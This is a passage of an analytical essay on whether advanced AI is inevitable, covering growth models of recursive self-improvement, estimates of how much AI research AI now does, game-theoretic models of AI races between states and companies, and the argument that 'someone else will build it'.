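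Fisher and Severini say the two camps differ on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead people can reasonably predict technology, and whether innovation will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. They think technical expertise cannot settle these questions. An engineer may know exactly how a language model works and still rely on a general picture of history to predict what will follow it. They also warn that people who believe a transformation is coming feel pressure to achieve it first, which can help bring it about.

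Some of these pictures have produced testable forecasts. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later the skeptic Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would level off at about 72% of the population. The share in the United States is now about 92%. Both men chose a curve that suited their view of history, and neither curve matched the later data.

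People can also like a view of history for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *There Is Only One Technology*, Miessler (2026) writes that AI became inevitable when people first tied a chipped stone to a stick, and says he likes this idea because it takes guilt and blame out of the conversation. To criticise that attitude, Drago coined the term "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Miessler does accept, however, that chance affects which branches of technology people explore first.

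### Autonomous agents and assisting tools

Barnett and his co-founders argue from their account of history that AI agents that do whole jobs will replace tools that help people work. They expect tools to dominate only while AI is too limited to work alone. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms with no people present.

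Suppose a tool instantly does all of a job except a share h that still needs a person. One worker can then do at most 1/h times as many jobs as before, or ten times as many if h is 10%. An agent that needs no human help isn't limited by workers' time. This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, and because many companies want them, one company's refusal would make little difference to whether they are built.

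Whether agents then displace tools depends on costs that cannot be inferred from the history of invention. Suppose a job once took $100 of labour, and a tool that costs $4 to run now does all but 1% of the work. The job now costs $5, but a fully autonomous agent with the same running cost would do it for $4. In a competitive market, that 20% saving could be enough to drive out the workers who use the tool. But if insurance, errors or a tax added more than $1 to each job done without a person, the assisted worker would be cheaper. Customers may also want a human to take responsibility, as they often do with doctors.

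The room-cleaning example also leaves out other designs, such as the most familiar cleaning robot, a small disc that vacuums floors without supervision and does nothing else. Drago favours powerful but narrow AI, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Mechanize essay says that people can easily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. If narrow systems and assisting tools can do most of what fully autonomous agents do, that principle counts against the essay's conclusion.

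Drago hopes that tools that assist workers can compete with agents that replace them, but much of his evidence dates from 2025, when agents were unreliable and the tools were already worth using. Agents have become much more capable since, which weakens that part of his case. The history of solar power gives him a better argument. Governments subsidised it before it could compete, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more. Assisting tools could improve in the same way, because millions of workers have a reason to buy whatever keeps them employable. However, those workers can pay only while they have wages. If agents replace them before the tools become good and cheap enough, the market for the tools may disappear, even if a few more years of development would have made them competitive.

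## From steady progress to runaway progress

AI companies have a special reason to want autonomous agents. Agents that can do AI research might help build better agents, which would then do better research. The third premise of the inevitability argument, that the path of improvement leads to machines that improve themselves, depends on this loop. Engineers made computers more efficient for more than seventy years without progress running away, because people did the research and their numbers grew slowly. Progress runs away only if machines do much of the research and each improvement speeds up the work more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

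### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks a loop of this kind has been running since life began. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) describes his law of accelerating returns, which says that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage. Evolution produced people, and people now use technology to build better technology, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimates that this rate doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of its opening years. The arithmetic works if each decade counts at its final rate, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460.

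Even if the law is true, it predicts ordinary exponential growth, not a sudden break. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the level of technology soon doubles every decade too. Such growth never becomes infinite, and the point where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards, which Kurzweil calls the "knee", depends on the scale of the graph.

Theodore Modis has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic, though his own forecast for the internet proved too low. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. He places the knee of the curve no later than about 13% of the way to that ceiling. At the 13% mark, a pure exponential with the same start would be about 15% above the S-curve, and the trend could grow by only another factor of about eight.

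In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis also accuses Kurzweil of failing to define terms precisely, check figures or estimate uncertainties. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, twenty years after his own first forecast, Modis reported that an exponential trend would have produced "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that he had seen none. Kurzweil's more concrete forecasts have also run late. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, but his own data put the true figure about a hundred times lower.

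The shortfall in computing is better evidence than the missing milestones, because a defender of Kurzweil could call the smartphone or deep learning a milestone and nobody could prove otherwise. Modis is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever. But we can rarely tell from early data how high the ceiling is, and when one technology levels off, engineers may switch to another. Kurzweil makes this last point about Moore's law, which he regards as only one of several methods that have sustained the growth of computing. We can't tell from either man's curve whether AI will speed up its own development, because both curves are extrapolated from a past in which people did the research.

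### The threshold for runaway growth

Economists have a standard model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form,

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, the capability a system gains from a given amount of computation. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means they make new discoveries easier, and a negative φ means they make them harder because the easy ideas have already been found. The exponent λ measures the return to extra effort, and is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

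With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A rises over time only if φ is above 1. AI changes this by supplying the effort. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so that L grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(φ+λ)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ+λ−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the last. The growth rate rises when φ + λ is above 1, stays constant when it equals 1 and falls when it is below 1.

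| φ + λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger, so a small difference in the exponents matters a great deal. With an exponent of 1.2, the infinite series of doublings would finish in 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. That date would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

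No real technology can reach it. By the 126th doubling, the formula would require engineers to double the efficiency of AI in less than a second. Any task takes some minimum number of operations, each operation takes time and energy, and the number of chips is finite. The formula fails even earlier if each improvement requires a new training run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and under the formula, doublings would be that short after the first ten. Every such series of doublings therefore levels off in something like one of Modis's S-curves.

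The threshold still matters, because a thousandfold improvement in six years could produce machines far beyond any person, even if a plateau followed. Machines could also surpass people with φ + λ below 1 if steady progress went on for long enough, so I. J. Good was wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once they did. Without an explosion, society would have much more time to adapt or to stop.

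### When ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists studied how much research it takes to keep technologies improving. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this work as showing that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

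That finding tests only one of the two exponents, so it does not rule out an explosion, though it is often taken to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, who point out that growth can still accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given research team can achieve by 29%. But if the team doubles as well, its extra effort raises the growth rate by 62%, for a net gain of 15%. Human research teams could not double each time technology did, but teams made up of copies of an AI system might.

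In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Nick Bostrom, for example, suggested that a machine might get easier to improve as it became more powerful. According to *Summary*, an online outline of Thorstad's article, Bostrom inferred this from a doubling of machine intelligence every 18 months. In the model above, that amounts to setting φ at 1. If λ were also 1, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the whole series would take twice as long as the first doubling.

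Thorstad replies that computing power has doubled at roughly that rate, but intelligence has not. Over fifty years of exponential improvement in hardware, machines have become more intelligent much more slowly, which suggests that making them more intelligent has been getting harder.

Thorstad is right that twice the computing power is not twice the intelligence. But intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it has grown quickly or slowly depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The loop depends on how much extra research a better machine can do, which is the same on any scale. His objection is therefore a better reason to ask for evidence than to predict that the loop will fail. In 2024 there was little evidence to examine, because AI did hardly any AI research.

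### Estimates for AI

More than twenty researchers took up the question in September 2026, among them the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, combine the two exponents into a single number, the return to research effort:

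r = λ/(1 − φ)

In the long run, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If φ is below 1, r is greater than 1 exactly when φ + λ is greater than 1.

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed in this range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the uncertainty is substantial. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from having more computers to run experiments on, because AI companies were adding chips as well as researchers during the years studied.

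These figures describe a world in which AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

where e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points an AI system gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each extra point must then add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for instance, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching between the two made its research 15% more productive.

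The actual gain appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the company's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

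Their conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central values, each point would have to add only 8%, and the reported gain would be enough. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, the threshold would fall about as far. Combining the two sets of estimates is rough because they come from different methods. But the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be very reassuring.

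A formula in the paper also suggests a wider gap. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth about as much to a company as running 16–35% more copies of the same model. If companies spend their money sensibly, extra copies help research only in proportion to the share of the research budget already spent on running AI. For one point to add 15% to total effort, that share would have to be somewhere between half and all of the budget. No company publishes the figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments.

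### How much AI research AI does

AI's part in the work has grown very quickly. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues. AI now takes part in decisions that used to need an experienced researcher. When Anthropic compared the next research steps chosen by people and by Claude, Claude Mythos Preview chose better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

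None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. If AI took all the human labour out of 26% of the work and left the rest unchanged, researchers would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, because AI may do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Lines of code are an even weaker guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research is not eight times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that checking the code has become the bottleneck.

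In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers put their gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that people judge such gains badly, and in an earlier METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Even so, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI does all of it.

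Spending shows at least that researchers find the systems worth paying for. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending over 250 working days would come to about $150,000 per researcher.

METR has also tested agents on a real research problem, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let each spend up to $10,000, but they contributed little. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. At that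 rate, $10,000 would have bought only about 4% from human researchers, so the models did less badly than their small contribution first suggests.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to orchard robots that can reach only the low-hanging fruit. Once the robots have picked the low branches bare, adding more of the same height doesn't help, and someone has to build a taller one for the harvest to continue. A burst of discoveries just after a new model arrives is therefore poor evidence of lasting acceleration.

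### Where the loop could stall

Even very good AI researchers might speed up only part of the work. Suppose the cost of training a model divides equally between two processes, and AI can improve just one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the neglected part limits it.

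Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and by one estimate about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but small experiments sometimes predict what will work at a large scale, and better methods might make such predictions more reliable.

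Some improvements also help only large models. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only until the available chips became the limit, and further progress would require new data centres. The loop would then run only as fast as construction, which neighbours and governments can interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

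Rising income from AI can loosen these limits by paying for more chips and data. This second loop adds to the first and could in principle push growth over the threshold when software alone would not, but it is much slower.

The speed of feedback from the world is another constraint. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result without waiting for anyone, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore accelerate in subjects where answers are quick to check, including parts of AI research, while progress elsewhere stayed slow. The result might be superhuman AI programmers and mathematicians but no Singularity in Vinge's sense, unless the AI programmers found a way for machines to learn from far less experience.

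### What would settle the question

Experts disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In August 2025 METR reported forecasts of whether growth in "effective compute", which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. All three numbers could be reasonable, since a system could build its successor no faster than people do.

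AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much computing power they use for each new model, so that outsiders could work out how fast algorithms are improving. They also want to know how the companies divide research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI. The best test of how much each new model helps research would be to randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare their results. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would change little, experiments are the bottleneck, and adding millions of AI researchers would not remove it.

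Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on the same matters, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. The telling sign that the loop sustains itself would be algorithms that improved faster and faster while spending on people and hardware stayed constant. Faster progress would not by itself prove this, since companies have been roughly tripling their staff and chips every year, and that growth alone could explain it.

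## Competition, and the argument that someone else will build it

AI companies add staff and chips so quickly partly because they expect their rivals to do the same. The fourth premise of the inevitability argument, that no one can hold out, depends on that expectation. Vinge asserted this premise without showing why governments could not agree to stop. Later writers have tried to work out when competition leaves people no choice, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous the technology is and what the winner gets.

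### Military and economic survival

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Groups may choose their tools and institutions for any reason, including faith, taste or fear, but rivals may conquer or outproduce those whose choices leave them weak. The choices that last are those that make groups rich or strong, just as adopters of a useful technology come to outnumber everyone else if they grow faster.

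Dafoe thought this could reconcile the view that societies shape their technology with the view that technology follows its own course. Each can be right at a different scale. Someone who studies one factory over ten years sees managers, workers and officials arguing over what to install, while someone who compares continents over a thousand years sees mostly the choices that survived. England's lack of sawmills looks like a real choice at the smaller scale and a brief delay at the larger one.

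The mechanism also requires rivals who can punish a bad choice, and a technology that greatly affects wealth or military strength. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, and that leaders do more to speed up technology adoption when they fear attack or coercion. If they are right, the pressure to adopt should fall when tensions ease.

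Dafoe's mechanism is hard to apply to AI because it works most visibly over long periods, while the dispute about AI concerns the next few years or decades. Competition can act that fast if leaders adopt a technology because they expect to be defeated without it, but then the outcome depends on their forecasts, which may be wrong. Competition also cannot weed out every mistake, because if an AI disaster killed both those who adopted the technology and those who didn't, no wiser group would survive to replace the reckless ones.

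The best-known popular statement of the idea is *Meditations On Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander argues that once one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something everyone values, the others must sacrifice it too or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. With overfishing, for example, each crew keeps everything it catches but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so all of them may overfish a sea they would all like to preserve. Alexander personifies this system as Moloch, an ancient god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He explains, in a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, that imagining the system as an agent makes it more obvious that nobody is in charge of it.

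Alexander's essay describes many situations in which individually sensible choices produce a result that everyone dislikes. He considers whether an authoritarian state could escape these traps, but expects it would lose to less constrained foreign rivals. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", something powerful enough to protect human values from competition. Whether AI is one of these traps depends on the payoffs.

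### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each race to build superhuman AI or hold back. A state that wins alone gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, or if both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 50. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 300.

Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. A state that races against a restrained rival can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. If both race, each can expect 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 300 = −2.5. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with higher risks.

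| A state's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff with risks of 10% and 15% | Payoff with risks of 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Hold back | 60 | 20 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Race | −2.5 | −37.5 |
| Hold back | Race | −30 | −60 |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and each expects −2.5, although each could have had 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not be enough, because each state could gain 10 by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties larger than this gain and a good chance of catching a state that cheats.

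At the higher risks, each state does best by copying its rival. Both outcomes in which they act alike are stable, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone. Their beliefs about each other decide which one they reach. If q is the probability that the rival will race, racing pays when

20(1 − q) − 37.5q > 50(1 − q) − 60q

This is true when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A state that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of racing should hold back.

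The first game turns into the second when the risk from a lone racer passes 12.5%. All these numbers are invented, so we can't use them to tell which game real governments are playing. But two people could agree about every payoff and still disagree about whether a state should race, just because one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 20%.

The blog Nintil replied to Alexander that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish, perhaps 95% selfish instead of 100%. That would not quite be enough in the first game, where a state would prefer to hold back alongside a restrained rival only if it gave the rival's payoff more than an eighth of the weight it gave its own.

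### Whether a shared catastrophe deters

More detailed models also differ on whether states will stop if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

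If the states think a loss of control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may face a game of trust like the second one above. It is also possible that the leader pauses but the state behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less and when neither state is sure that racing could succeed.

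Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that room is growing as people take the danger more seriously. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. But polls and open letters are weak evidence of what heads of government believe. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

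Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that once a race is under way, the size of a catastrophe that would hit everyone has no effect on when competitors deploy their systems. In the two-state game, suppose the rival will certainly race, and the risk of catastrophe is p whether one state races or both do. Racing is then worth 50(1 − p) − 300p, and holding back is worth −300p. The expected loss from catastrophe, 300p, is the same either way, so racing is better for any p below 1.

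Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy AI despite expecting a net loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes deployment less valuable without making competitors wait longer to deploy. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter them, because the winner's prize would remain intact.

Much of the disagreement arises because Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's decision as open, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. If the rival would hold back, the risk of catastrophe does not cancel out when a state compares racing with holding back, because the state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back too. Tan's result therefore supports acting before a race starts more than it supports giving up. It also matters whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the higher-risk game, a state would do better to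 hold back even against a rival who raced if the risk with two racers were above about 31% instead of 25%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, which is one reason to expect extra danger.

The incentive to race depends on the prize as much as the risk. If the winner in the lower-risk game had to give 25 of its 100 to the loser, a state racing against a restrained rival could expect only 37.5, so both could hold back without either wanting to cheat. Tan proposes sharing the prize this way and imposing legal liability for unsafe deployment. Liability could deter a company from taking risks, but nobody could enforce it if a catastrophe destroyed the courts.

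Winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, may also bring less benefit than competitors expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If coming second is tolerable, competitors have much less reason to risk a catastrophe to avoid it.

### How dangerous a race becomes

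In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume a race and calculate how much safety the competitors will give up. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

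A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

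se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

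| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, a leading team that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Arms control inspections could therefore add to the risk, since they would show each side how close the other was. But secrecy also makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

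More teams usually mean more danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. For example, if e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

Every team in the model competes, so the model can't show whether a race is unavoidable. But the race can be nearly harmless or almost certain to end badly, depending on factors people can partly influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

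### Whether AI is an arms race at all

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks people are too quick to call the situation an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she starts with an ordinary arms race, in which each side loses 1 by building weapons and whoever has more weapons takes 10 from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone is destroyed. Now nobody has a reason to build, even if a rival seems determined to. If building destroys everyone only half the time, each side does best by copying the other, as in the second game above.

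In a 2023 article in TIME, Grace argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might do so too, and he thinks he would be more careful than Bob. She returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, where she imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies could do the same. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which by seeing its neighbours hurry.

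Grace describes friends who argue that a rival will build AI anyway and may have worse values, so even a small chance of a good outcome justifies trying to get there first. She answers with a model in which unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. Even then, a player who would sometimes lose something valuable by letting the rival win does best to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but they show that the case for racing can fail even when the danger looks modest.

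A stronger reply is that leaders may think the danger is lower than Grace fears, or may care more about winning. In the higher-risk game, a leader who thought the risks were 10% and 15% would act as if playing the first game. So would a leader who accepted the higher risks but valued winning alone at 150 instead of 100, because racing against a restrained rival would then yield 60. Personal rewards can have the same effect. Grace points out in TIME that most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot.

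This reply explains why a race could happen even if it were against almost everyone's interests. It does not show that the race is inevitable, because leaders can change their minds about the risk, and governments can change what companies gain by winning. Grace notes that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because nearly everyone can see that it is a bad idea. If the danger from AI were equally obvious, states could hold back without much trust in one another. But evidence that convincing may arrive late, and until then some leaders will probably keep believing they can win safely.

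### If I don't, someone else will

Barnett and colleagues claim that AI agents will inevitably replace human workers, and conclude that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten this revolution or wait for others to start it. Many people use the same reasoning on a smaller scale. An engineer may take a job at an AI company because someone else would fill it, and a company may build a dangerous system because a competitor would.

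Predicting that someone will do something does not justify doing it. If a wallet lies open on a train, somebody may well take the cash, but that does not entitle the first passenger who sees it to the money. Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be good because it would bring abundance and cures that could greatly extend people's lives. If they are right, those benefits are a reason to build it whether or not it is inevitable. But if automation would be a disaster, its inevitability would not be a reason to bring it on sooner.

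However, inevitability can make one person's choice matter less. If an engineer refuses to build a machine and a replacement would build the same one just as quickly and carefully, the refusal changes only who does the work. The refusal matters more if the replacement would do the work differently.

How much one refusal slows AI is easier to estimate than its other effects. When one engineer refuses to work on AI, employers have to offer slightly higher pay, which attracts some new people and leads employers to hire slightly fewer. If workers and employers respond equally strongly to pay, total AI employment falls by half a person. An unusually talented researcher may be harder to replace. If one company stops alone, the delay is at most about as long as its lead over the next company, unless that competitor also slows down because it has no one left to chase or copy. A lead of a few months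 is therefore poor evidence that one company's restraint could delay AI by years.

Mechanize's own essay suggests that a single company can affect how soon automation arrives. Its call for engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable" makes sense only if they can affect the timing. If their work brings automation forward, automation would arrive later without it.

A company that is more careful than its rivals can lower the risk of disaster by joining the race, but it may also raise the risk by making everyone hurry. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster and a careless one 20%. If the careful company stays out and the careless one wins, the risk is 20%, so the careful company seems to have a duty to join. But if the race raises their risks to 18% and 28%, and each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 23%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed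 out. A company also cannot safely assume that it is the careful one, since its rivals probably think the same of themselves.

Whoever replaces a team that refuses to build general agents might also build something different. One team's refusal will not keep general agents from appearing, but its members can instead work on tools for workers or narrow scientific systems that would otherwise come later or not at all. A law that applied to every company would restrict the replacements too, so a government's decision is not necessarily futile just because one engineer or company can be replaced.

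### How belief in a race can start one

In the higher-risk game, two states that each thought the other 50% likely to race would both hold back. If officials on both sides came to believe the probability was 60%, both would race, even though the technology and the payoffs had not changed. An observer might then conclude that the race had always been inevitable.

Some writers think talk of an AI race is already having this effect. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how leading AI companies and their investors went from talking optimistically about benefits for everyone to presenting AI as a contest that one side must lose. She argues that this helps win government support at home but also gives China a reason to join a risky race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* likewise predicts that the perception of an arms race will speed up AI development.

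Grace worries that talk of a race also makes people give up on agreements. If they assume their rivals are determined to win no matter what, they see no point in asking them to slow down. She had earlier pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. The same could be true the other way round.

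Nobody has measured how much of the investment in AI comes from this kind of talk, and governments have other evidence to consider. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to the 2025 call for a prohibition by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba. Its chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is a good reason to doubt that China would stop if America stopped alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept a joint pause, since American companies were making similar plans.

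Friendlier language would not be enough to end a race either. Even in the game with two stable outcomes, a state that secretly planned to race would want its rival to hold back, because its expected payoff would then be 20 instead of −37.5. Honest and dishonest states would therefore both promise restraint. A rival could trust that promise only with evidence that is costly to fake, such as large data centres standing idle.

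## Technologies that were held back

Game theory can show when rivals might hold back a technology, but we need history to know whether they ever do. If the claim that technology can't be stopped covered all technology, one useful technology that people could have built but gave up for good would refute it. Defenders of the claim usually limit it to technologies that bring a large advantage, so it matters how much advantage people gave up and for how long.

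### How researchers collect cases

Maas has compiled one of the two main collections of cases where technologies were held back. In comments on an online forum, he describes about 160 candidate cases, with ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI. He calls the ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis.

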